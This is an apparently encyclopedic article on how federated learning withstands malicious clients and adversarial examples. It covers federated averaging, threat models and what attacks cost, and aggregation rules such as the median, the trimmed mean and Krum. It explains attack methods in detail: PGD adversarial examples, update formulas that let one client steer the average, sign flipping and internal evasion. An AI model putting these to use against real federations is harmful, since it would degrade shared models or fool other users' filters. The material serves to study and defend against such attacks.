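# Robustness of federated learning to malicious clients and adversarial examples

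## Federated training and adversarial examples

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phone owners or hospitals, without the parties sharing that data. Each party, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared *global model*. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name and introduced the field's standard algorithm, federated averaging. Google uses federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple has used it for Siri. Groups of hospitals have used it to train models on their medical records, and banks have used it on payment data to detect fraud.

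In federated learning, the server cannot see a client's training data, so it cannot directly check that the client trained honestly. Every client also receives the model, so whoever controls a client can search for inputs the model gets wrong. Research on the robustness of federated learning addresses both weaknesses, building on the round of training that produces the model and the search for inputs that fool it.

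### One round of federated averaging

Let $w_t$ stand for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$. Client $i$ holds $m_i$ examples, and $F_i(w)$ is the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) of a model $w$ on them. Training looks for the $w$ with the lowest average loss over all clients' examples together. A round has five steps:

1. The server selects $n$ clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
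2. The server sends each of them $w_t$.
3. Each client makes a copy, $w_i \leftarrow w_t$, and improves it by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch $b$ of its examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and steps against the gradient: $w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \nabla F_i(w_i; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It goes on until it has passed through its data $E$ times.
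4. Each client returns its *update*, $u_i = w_i - w_t$.
5. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, u_i, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i .$$

In the original algorithm, clients return the whole of $w_i$ and the server averages these, which gives the same result as averaging updates because the weights $m_i/m$ sum to one. The form with updates shows more clearly where a defence can act. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, write the last step as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s\, A(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, where $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate and $A$ is the *aggregation rule*, any function that turns $n$ updates into one. Federated averaging is the case where $A$ is the weighted mean and $\eta_s = 1$. They reported that the mean was then the only rule used in deployed applications.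 It requires the server to trust much of what clients send, including the value each reports for $m_i$.

McMahan and colleagues compared their algorithm with a simpler baseline, FedSGD, in which each client computes one gradient per round on all its data. The update is then $u_i = -\eta \nabla F_i(w_t)$, and the server's step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m} \nabla F_i(w_t),$$

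which is ordinary gradient descent on the participants' pooled data. FedSGD is faithful to the pooled problem but slow, since a whole round of communication buys a single step. In federated averaging, a client with 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps before it reports back. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy and 20 rounds of federated averaging with those settings. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the gap shrank to 483 rounds against 229.

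Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can give a bad model, as McMahan and colleagues found with two digit classifiers trained from different random starting points. When both networks started from the same point and then trained on different data, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Step 2 provides a new common starting point in each round.

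### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings that use this algorithm but otherwise have little in common. A *cross-device* federation has up to ten billion clients, such as phones or sensors. The server cannot address a specific client, and 5% or more of those selected for a round drop out. A typical device takes part only once in a training task, so algorithms cannot rely on clients storing anything from earlier rounds. A *cross-silo* federation has between two and about a hundred clients, usually organisations, which have known identities, are almost always available, and can take part in every round.

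*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the first kind, a Japanese language model for Google's Gboard that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 devices per round. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average.

The same paper reports that Google has since moved Gboard training to a design in which phones upload their training data once, in encrypted form. The whole training loop runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware that hides its contents from the operator and can prove which program it is running. In the Japanese case, phones sent 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and training used all of them. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the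 same group, had already redefined federated learning around clients' control over their data, dropping the requirement that the data stay on the device.

The change matters for robustness because a malicious phone no longer computes the update and no longer receives the model in every round, though it can still upload false data. So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. Most research on attacks and defences assumes the older five-step design.

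Cross-silo federations still follow the older pattern, with much larger models. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear security laboratories that train language models on proprietary data none of them may export. It also describes a run across four supercomputers at three other US laboratories, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on chemistry tasks. Each machine got a different branch of chemistry, such as reaction chemistry or property prediction. Over eight rounds, the test loss of the global model fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the global model consistently beat the models that individual facilities trained alone.

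### Data that differ from client to client

That chemistry split is an example of *non-IID* data. Data is IID ("independent and identically distributed") if every client's dataset is a random sample from one common pool, in which case each client's loss approximates the loss over all clients' data. Real clients' data is hardly ever IID. Avent and colleagues list several ways clients differ. The mix of labels can vary (few people outside Australia photograph kangaroos), and inputs with the same label can look different, as when people's handwriting slants differently. The same label can also cover different things, such as parked cars with and without snow on them, and the same input can have different labels, since two people may continue one sentence with different words. Clients also hold very different amounts of data.

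Most experiments simulate only the first kind, label skew, by dividing up a public dataset. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw for each client a list of class shares $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha > 0$ is the *concentration parameter*. As $\alpha$ grows, every client's mix approaches $p$. As it shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class. With three equally common classes and 500 images per client, two clients might look like this (the counts are illustrative):

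| | Cats | Dogs | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large α, client A | 171 | 160 | 169 |
| Large α, client B | 163 | 172 | 165 |
| Small α, client A | 488 | 12 | 0 |
| Small α, client B | 0 | 41 | 459 |

Hsu and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, among 100 clients. With five clients per round and one local pass each, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% as the clients' data became more skewed, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data. Server momentum, which carries part of each round's update into later rounds, kept accuracy above 75%.

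Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$ each class gets a parameter of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the other common convention, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1})$, in which each class gets the full 0.5. A class makes up 10% of a client's data on average under both conventions, but the standard deviation is about 24 percentage points under the first and 12 under the second. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead uses a Dirichlet draw for each class to decide what fraction of its images goes to each client, so clients differ in how much data they hold as well as in its class mix. The 2026 paper treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe heterogeneity, while the 2023 paper goes down to 0.001. A claim that a defence "works on non-IID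 data" therefore means little without the value of α and the partitioning method.

### Why local models come apart

Within a round, local training on different data moves the clients' copies of the model in different directions. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this *client drift*, and a model with one parameter can show it. Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data. Client 1 has the loss $F_1(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, lowest at 0, and client 2 has $F_2(w) = \tfrac{3}{2}(w-4)^2$, lowest at 4. Their average loss is lowest at $w = 3$, nearer to client 2's minimum because client 2's loss rises more steeply.

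If the global model starts at 3, the two gradients under FedSGD are $3$ and $-3$, so they cancel and the model stays at the best point. Under federated averaging with many local steps, client 1 moves to 0 and client 2 to 4. Their updates of $-3$ and $+1$ average to $-1$, which moves the global model to 2, the midpoint of the two clients' optima. It stays there because the next round's updates, $-2$ and $+2$, cancel. The average loss at 2 is 4, compared with 3 at the best point.

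Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Smaller steps reduce drift but slow training. Their remedy is for each client to keep an estimate of how its direction differs from the average and correct for it at every step. Clients must therefore store this estimate between rounds, which is practical for institutions but not for phones that take part only once. Drift also affects security. The two clients in this example are honest but send updates of opposite sign, so a server that looks for malicious clients among the updates that disagree with the rest may flag honest ones.

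The divergence within a round is temporary, since the next broadcast resets every client to the same global model. It becomes permanent with personalisation, where training ends with a different model for each client. Avent and colleagues point out that a single global model may be the wrong goal when the correct answer to the same input differs between clients. In their extreme case, each client has only one label, and a good global model may be very hard to find, while a perfect local model always outputs that label. Personalisation also matters when the models are used, because an input that fools one client's model may not fool another's.

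### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The change must be limited, because otherwise replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would count. The most common limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker may add to the input $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ whose entries are all at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, use $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on CIFAR-10, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel, and 0.3 on MNIST's plain black-and-white digits.

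The standard way to find such a perturbation is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss. With $y$ for the correct label and $s$ for the step size, one step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{k} + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{k}, y)\big)\right).$$

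The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by $s$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. If a pixel started at 100, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $s = 2$, four steps upward take it to 108, and further upward steps leave it there. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

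In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested PGD's reliability by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Accuracy under PGD is still only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, since other attacks may succeed where PGD fails, and researchers later built stronger ones.

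PGD needs the model's weights. An outsider attacking a company's model usually lacks them, and has to build adversarial examples against a similar model and hope the examples transfer. A federated client receives the weights in step 2 of every round, so it can run PGD on the model directly. Without a defence, federated models are as vulnerable as any others. Zhang and colleagues found that 40 steps of PGD cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained federated models to zero on all six image datasets they tried.

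The main defence is *adversarial training*. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The attacker tries to find the worst allowed perturbation of each example (the inner maximum), while the trainer looks for weights whose loss is low even on those worst cases (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights for each batch, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch. With ten PGD steps, this requires about eleven gradient computations where normal training needs one. In a federation, each client does this work on its own data during step 3, which is a heavy load for a phone.

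### Two moments of attack

An adversary can therefore attack the model during training or once it is in use. During training, the adversary can use the clients it controls to corrupt the data they train on in step 3 or alter the updates they send in step 4. Either attack damages the shared weights. Once the model is in use, the adversary changes the input and leaves the weights as they are.

Some attacks involve both training and inference. In a *backdoor* attack, poisoned updates teach the model to misbehave only on inputs with a certain mark or property, and the attacker later supplies such inputs. Avent and colleagues also raise the possibility of poisoning a federation to weaken its adversarial training, so that ordinary adversarial examples work better. A malicious client is well placed to do this because it receives the weights that PGD needs and influences the next weights.

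## Threat models: what the adversary wants, knows and controls

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an adversary wants, knows and controls. In federated learning, these assumptions largely determine the result of an experiment. An attack that ruins the global model when the adversary controls a quarter of the clients may barely affect it when the adversary controls one client in ten thousand. Researchers disagree about which of these adversaries a real federation faces.

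### The dimensions of an attack

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | General damage to accuracy; chosen errors; fooling the finished model with altered inputs |
| Knowledge of the model | None; a similar model; the exact parameters |
| Knowledge of the aggregation rule | Unknown; known |
| Knowledge of honest clients | Nothing; data resembling theirs; their actual updates |
| Access to a malicious client | Its training data only; the update it sends |
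| Timing | Once, before training; in every round that includes a malicious client; after training |
| Share of clients | From a single client to half of them |

*Untargeted poisoning* aims to degrade the model's overall performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues class it as an attack on availability because it makes the service worse for everyone. Backdoors and other targeted attacks aim to cause chosen errors, for example on ten particular images, on cars in front of a striped background, or on any picture the attacker has marked. *Evasion* uses adversarial examples against the finished model.

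Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted attacks the most relevant type of poisoning for commercial services, partly because they are hard to notice. Suppose a federation could reach 85% accuracy on handwritten characters, but an attack holds it to around 80%. The operator has no independent benchmark and may assume 80% is the best achievable accuracy, while a competitor benefits from the lower performance.

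Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary just as widely. Most researchers assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule, on the usual principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. They disagree more about what the attacker knows of honest clients. Some of the strongest published attacks compute the malicious update from the honest updates of the same round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) calls this impractical because the adversary would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the server's deadline. At the other extreme, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) assumes an attacker who has only the global models that the server sends out. *XFED* (2026) also drops the common assumption that malicious clients share data and updates.

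The two main kinds of poisoning differ in what the adversary can access. In *data poisoning*, the adversary corrupts a client's training data, and the client's unaltered software computes the update. A simple version is label flipping. For example, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the adversary relabels every example of class $y$ as class $9-y$. In *model poisoning*, the adversary controls the software and writes the update directly.

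Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning because the update must be one that training on some dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but a hacked client can report any value. A phone can also process only a limited amount of data in a round, and they suggest capping the poisoned dataset at 100 times the size of the average honest one.

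### Two realistic ways to poison a large federation

Shejwalkar and colleagues combine three of these choices: data or model poisoning, with or without sight of the model, once or repeatedly. They reject six of the eight resulting threat models. Model poisoning requires control of a client's software, which exposes the model, so both threat models that combine model poisoning with no sight of the model are impossible. An adversary with that control has no reason to poison only data or attack only once, which removes three more. In the sixth, an adversary who cannot see the model changes the poisoned data in every round, which is pointless because the adversary has nothing to adapt to.

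The two that remain are:

- **Data poisoning without sight of the model, done once before training.** The adversary needs no access to the app's internals, so it could hold up to about 0.1% of clients.
- **Model poisoning with sight of the model, repeated whenever the server selects a malicious client.** Breaking into devices is costly, so the adversary could hold up to about 0.01%.

The elimination leaves out a plausible mixed case, in which an adversary could break into a few phones to see the model and use what it learns to choose poisoned data for many others. In Google's newer Gboard design, training runs on protected servers, so an adversary who controls phones can only poison data.

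Earlier work on untargeted poisoning assumed that the adversary held 20% to 50% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply this assumption to Gboard, which had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million Android phones. Their own upper limits on the share of malicious clients come from surveys and discussions among federated-learning experts, and nobody has measured them in the field. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard's federation.

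### What a share of the clients costs

An adversary who wants real phones can buy them, for about $25 each by the same authors' estimate, and remove the operating system's protections. At that price the hardware alone would cost:

| Clients in the federation | 0.01% | 0.1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25 | $250 | $62,500 |
| 35.5 million (the Japanese Gboard run) | $89,000 | $890,000 | $222 million |
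| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $6.25 billion |

The adversary must also pay to run the phones. It has to avoid anti-malware services and Android's own checks for tampered devices, and it needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that such a team could earn more from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. This is a good argument about criminals who want money, but a weaker one about a competitor or government that wants to damage this particular model.

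The table also shows that the cost argument fails for small federations. The paper sets the same percentage ceilings for all cross-device federations, from a few thousand clients to billions, but the adversary pays per phone. In a federation of 10,000 clients, $2,500 buys 100 phones, or 1%, a hundred times the paper's ceiling for model poisoning. Assuming a low percentage of malicious clients is therefore reasonable for Gboard but not for a small company's app.

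Random selection of clients gives some further protection. If the adversary holds a share $p$ of a large federation and the server selects $n$ clients, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-device rounds of 25 to 50 clients. If $p = 0.01\%$ of clients are malicious and each round samples $n = 50$, one round in 200 (0.5%) would include a malicious client. The Japanese Gboard run had 6,500 devices per round, so the same share would put a malicious client in about 48% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that one malicious client in a round can stop a model trained by plain averaging from learning. With rounds as large as Gboard's, safety would therefore depend much more on limiting the effect of each update than on the chance that a round includes no malicious clients.

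Chen and colleagues use a smaller example to argue for selection. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an adversary who wants a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round must hold about 70 of the 100. This is correct, but the requirement is strict, since an adversary with 40 clients would average four per round. The paper also puts the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance of one particular client being picked in all five. An adversary with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one picked in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

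Their experiments assume that 1% to 10% of clients are malicious, well above the upper limits given by Shejwalkar and colleagues. With only 100 simulated clients, a single malicious client makes up 1%. *XFED* covers malicious shares from 1% to 30% even in its tests on 10,000 clients, with 100 selected per round.

### Fake clients, insiders and institutions

The prices given so far are for real devices running a real user's app, but an adversary may be able to register fake clients instead. *MPAF* (2022) describes how free Android emulators let one computer pose as many phones. The attacker fully controls the emulated phones and has no anti-malware software to evade. Shejwalkar and colleagues set this possibility aside, arguing that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

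Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish attackers who add fake clients from those who compromise real ones. They say that Gboard and Siri have protections that keep out large numbers of fake clients, but that federated apps built on third-party code may not. They also compare the costs of the two approaches for an attack on connected devices such as traffic cameras, assuming that criminals rent out hijacked devices at $1 each and that one device in 100 runs the target application. Getting 100 clients with real data would then take 10,000 devices and cost $10,000, while 100 fake clients would cost $100.

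Fakes do less damage because the attacker has no real data from which to estimate what honest updates look like. Mozaffari and colleagues found that a very small amount of real data makes up most of the difference. They trained an image generator on the data of a few hacked clients and gave its output to the fakes. The test federation had 1,000 clients, the CIFAR-10 images, and a server that took the median of the updates for each parameter. Attackers made up 20% of the clients:

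| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy of the global model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hacked | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 1 hacked, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |

Guessing would score 10%. The prices are assumptions, but the ratio between them would still roughly hold if they were far off. So malicious shares of 10% or 20% are realistic for a federation that cannot verify its clients, and the older literature's assumptions look less extreme.

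Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at the company that makes the app could control a double-digit percentage of clients. They exclude this case because the insider could probably control the server too, which falls outside the usual threat model. Excluding the case doesn't reduce the risk, and the reasoning overlooks suppliers. An attacker could take over devices by compromising a software kit that many apps include, a route the same paper mentions, without needing access to the server. A malicious server poses a different threat, to privacy, because it can inspect individual clients' updates unless cryptography hides them (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*).

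Cross-silo federations have so few clients that a single dishonest one can be a large share of the total, such as one hospital among ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that model poisoning is impractical between institutions. Banks and hospitals sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and risk criminal liability if they cheat. An outsider would have to break into an institution and stay there throughout training, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues describe ordinary data breaches as short-lived and able only to steal information. They conclude that the remaining danger is false data from an institution's own customers or patients.

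The contract argument is persuasive for a member that might be tempted to cheat, but the claim about outsiders is weaker. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, intruders stayed inside a software company for months and altered the product it shipped to customers. An equally patient attacker could alter a hospital's model updates, and would need to compromise only one hospital.

### Evasion needs only one client

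These cost arguments all concern poisoning, where the adversary's influence depends on how many of the updates it writes. An adversary who wants to fool the finished model does not need that influence. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who joins the federation once, keeps a copy of the model, and uses it, possibly after leaving, to craft adversarial examples against other clients. One client is enough regardless of the federation's size, so a $25 purchase could suffice where untargeted poisoning would take millions.

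Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) call this *internal evasion* in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their example is a spam filter that many users train together. A spammer joins as an ordinary user, adjusts messages until its own copy of the filter lets them through, and sends them to the other users. The spammer can behave honestly throughout training and craft the messages afterwards on its own computer, so neither the server nor any other client can detect the attack during training.

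How well the attack works depends on how closely the attacker's model matches the victim's. With a *white box*, the attacker has the victim's exact parameters. With a *black box*, it has none of them and must craft its examples on a substitute model. A *grey box* lies between, because the attacker's model shares some of its training with the victim's. Kim and colleagues arrange the possibilities by training method:

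| Adversary | Averaging (one shared model) | Personalised federated learning | Local training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | White box | Grey box | Black box |
| Outsider | Black box | Black box | Black box |

Under averaging, the spammer's copy is identical to the victim's filter, but under personalised federated learning it is only an approximation. If clients train alone, a participant knows no more than an outsider, but everyone loses the accuracy that comes from collaboration. Xiong and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box because its model's parameters need not equal the victim's. Under this grid the attacker is closer to grey-box, because both models start each round from the same global model.

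The outsider's row assumes that the operator keeps the finished model to itself. Raj P V and colleagues count the users of a finished service among outside adversaries, because these users have access to the final model. Google puts its finished keyboard models on users' phones (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*). Anyone who can extract such a model has white-box access to it without having taken part in training. This remains true if training moves onto protected servers, as Google has begun to do, as long as the finished model still goes to the phone.

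### Deployed federations and reported attacks

Gboard is the leading cross-device deployment. Xu and Zhang report that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now uses federated learning with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to hide any one user's contribution. According to InfoQ (2025), Google also uses a related system to find new words in over 900 languages, but it gathers statistics rather than training a model. Xiong and colleagues list Apple's Siri and credit analysis by financial institutions as applications.

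Besides the US laboratories already described, Canada is building a national network for health research. In September 2026 it was backing 14 projects with 55 partners, according to ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*. The platform is still in development, and its builders are testing its privacy protections with partners across the country, according to the Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

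Chen and colleagues examined 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All 14 offer plain federated averaging, but only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source framework Flower have built-in protection against malicious updates.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning a deployed federation. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are too expensive to be worthwhile. An attack that lowers a model's accuracy by a few points would look like an ordinary poor result, and operators have little reason to publicise the attacks they do find. Evasion would be even harder to trace, since a spam message tested against a copy of the filter looks like any other message that got through.

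## Robust aggregation: replacing the average

If the server simply averages client updates, a single malicious client can move the model anywhere it likes. Suppose five clients are training a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.075. The fifth sends −20. The mean of all five is −3.14, so the model moves in the wrong direction, about three times as far as the honest updates alone would have moved it.

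### How one client controls the mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that adds up the updates with fixed, nonzero weights can withstand even one such client. (*Byzantine* is the theory's word for a participant that may send anything.) With equal weights, the adversary picks any target $U$ and sends

$$u_{\text{mal}} = nU - \sum_{\text{honest } i} u_i .$$

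When the server averages, the honest updates cancel and $U$ remains. To reverse the sign of the example's honest mean, making the average −1.075, the adversary would send $5 \times (-1.075) - 4.3 = -9.675$, which is nine times the honest mean with its sign reversed. For $n$ clients the factor is $2n-1$, so in a round of 6,500 phones, like those of the Japanese Gboard model, it would be 12,999. Averaging does not prevent a client from sending an update that large.

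The formula requires the honest updates, which a real adversary may not have. Without them the adversary has less precise control over the average, but a large enough update still determines the average's direction. If the server weights clients by how many examples they report, the adversary can instead send an update of normal size and claim an enormous dataset, and the average will come out close to that update.

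*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives formulas for two simple attacks that use this weakness. In *sign flipping*, a malicious client computes its honest update $u$ and sends $-\lambda u$, with $\lambda > 0$. The −20 in the example corresponds to an honest update of 1.0 and $\lambda = 20$. If all honest updates were equal, $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ would reverse the average once $\lambda$ exceeded $(n-f)/f$. This threshold is 4 for one malicious client in five and 99 for one in a hundred. At $\lambda = 1$, a lone malicious client only slows training.

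In the *random-noise* attack, the client sends numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise has no preferred direction, so it works by obscuring the honest updates. It does more harm late in training, when honest updates differ less from one another. Both attacks are easy to carry out because the client needs to know nothing about the others, but they are also easy to stop because their updates look nothing like honest ones.

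### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replaced the mean with two long-established statistics and applied them to each parameter separately. Let $u_{i,j}$ be the value that client $i$ sends for parameter $j$. The *coordinate-wise median* is

$$A(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j},\dots,u_{n,j}).$$

For the *trimmed mean*, the server sorts the $n$ values for parameter $j$, drops the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest, and averages the rest. With $u_{(i),j}$ for the $i$-th smallest value,

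$$A(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} u_{(i),j} .$$

In the example the median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end removes −20 and 1.4 and leaves a mean of 0.97. Neither result equals the honest clients' mean of 1.075, but both are close, and neither would change if the malicious client had sent −20 million.

The median always lies between two honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The trimmed mean needs $k \ge f$. A malicious value can then survive the trimming only if the server has dropped at least one honest value beyond it on each side, so it too lies within the honest range. The server therefore has to guess $f$. If a second −20 replaced the 1.4 and the server still trimmed only one value per side, the trimmed mean would be −6.07, while the median of the same five values would be 0.8. Guessing too high is safer but discards more honest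 values.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST digits split among 40 machines, two of which trained on flipped labels. The updates from those two were moderate in size. With a simple linear classifier, plain averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when no machines were malicious. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

Both rules have a weakness because they treat each parameter separately. Suppose three honest clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The mean moves every parameter by a third, but the median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model does not change. Any change that only a minority of clients supports is lost in this way, whether those clients are malicious or just have unusual data.

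Small errors in each parameter also add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the two rules' errors with the lowest achievable error, assuming only that the variance of honest gradients is bounded in every direction. Both rules' errors are larger by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000.

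### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead judged each update as a whole. Choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others works against one malicious client but fails against two. In the example, a sixth client, also malicious, could send −3.14, the mean of the other five updates, which −20 has pulled away from the honest ones. Its squared distances add up to about 356. The lowest total among the honest updates is about 449, for 0.8, because −20 is so far away. The server would therefore choose −3.14.

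*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, counts only near neighbours. Each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. In the example each update has two neighbours that count:

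| Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, then 0.8 or 1.4 (a tie) | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| −20 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 432.64 + 441 = 873.64 |

Krum selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. It requires $n > 2f+2$, so tolerating one malicious client takes at least five clients. Colluding doesn't help, because a malicious update has at most $f-1$ accomplices. At least $n-2f-1$ of the neighbours counted in its score are therefore honest, and the condition makes that at least two. The malicious update has to be close to these honest updates to get a low score.

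Krum's main weakness is that it builds each new global model from one client's update and discards the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that, with no attackers, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and averaging reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients.

*Multi-Krum* averages $m$ updates instead. In the original version, the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has $m$ updates. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for this version. They also suggested a faster one, in which the server scores all updates once and averages the $m$ best, but left open whether it was safe. Multi-Krum brought accuracy in the comparison above back to 86.2%, and practitioners generally prefer it to Krum.

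The proof for the cheaper version came only in 2026, from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule $A$ by the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i - \bar u_S\rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar u_S$ their mean. The numerator is the rule's squared error and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates. In the example, the plain mean has a ratio of about 379 and Krum 0.12. A rule's *robustness coefficient* is the largest value the ratio can take over all possible updates and all choices of which $n-f$ clients are honest. For the plain mean it is infinite, and no rule can get below $f/(n-2f)$.

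With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, that floor is 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues bound Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and that of Multi-Krum with $m = n-f$ between 0.5 and 2.6. Because the ranges overlap, they don't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, but they are consistent with its better record in practice.

Bareilles and colleagues also count one more neighbour per update than Blanchard and colleagues did. In the example, this changes Krum's result from 1.0 to 1.1. Multi-Krum with $m=4$ leaves out only the update of −20 and returns 1.075, the mean of the honest updates.

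### One parameter among millions

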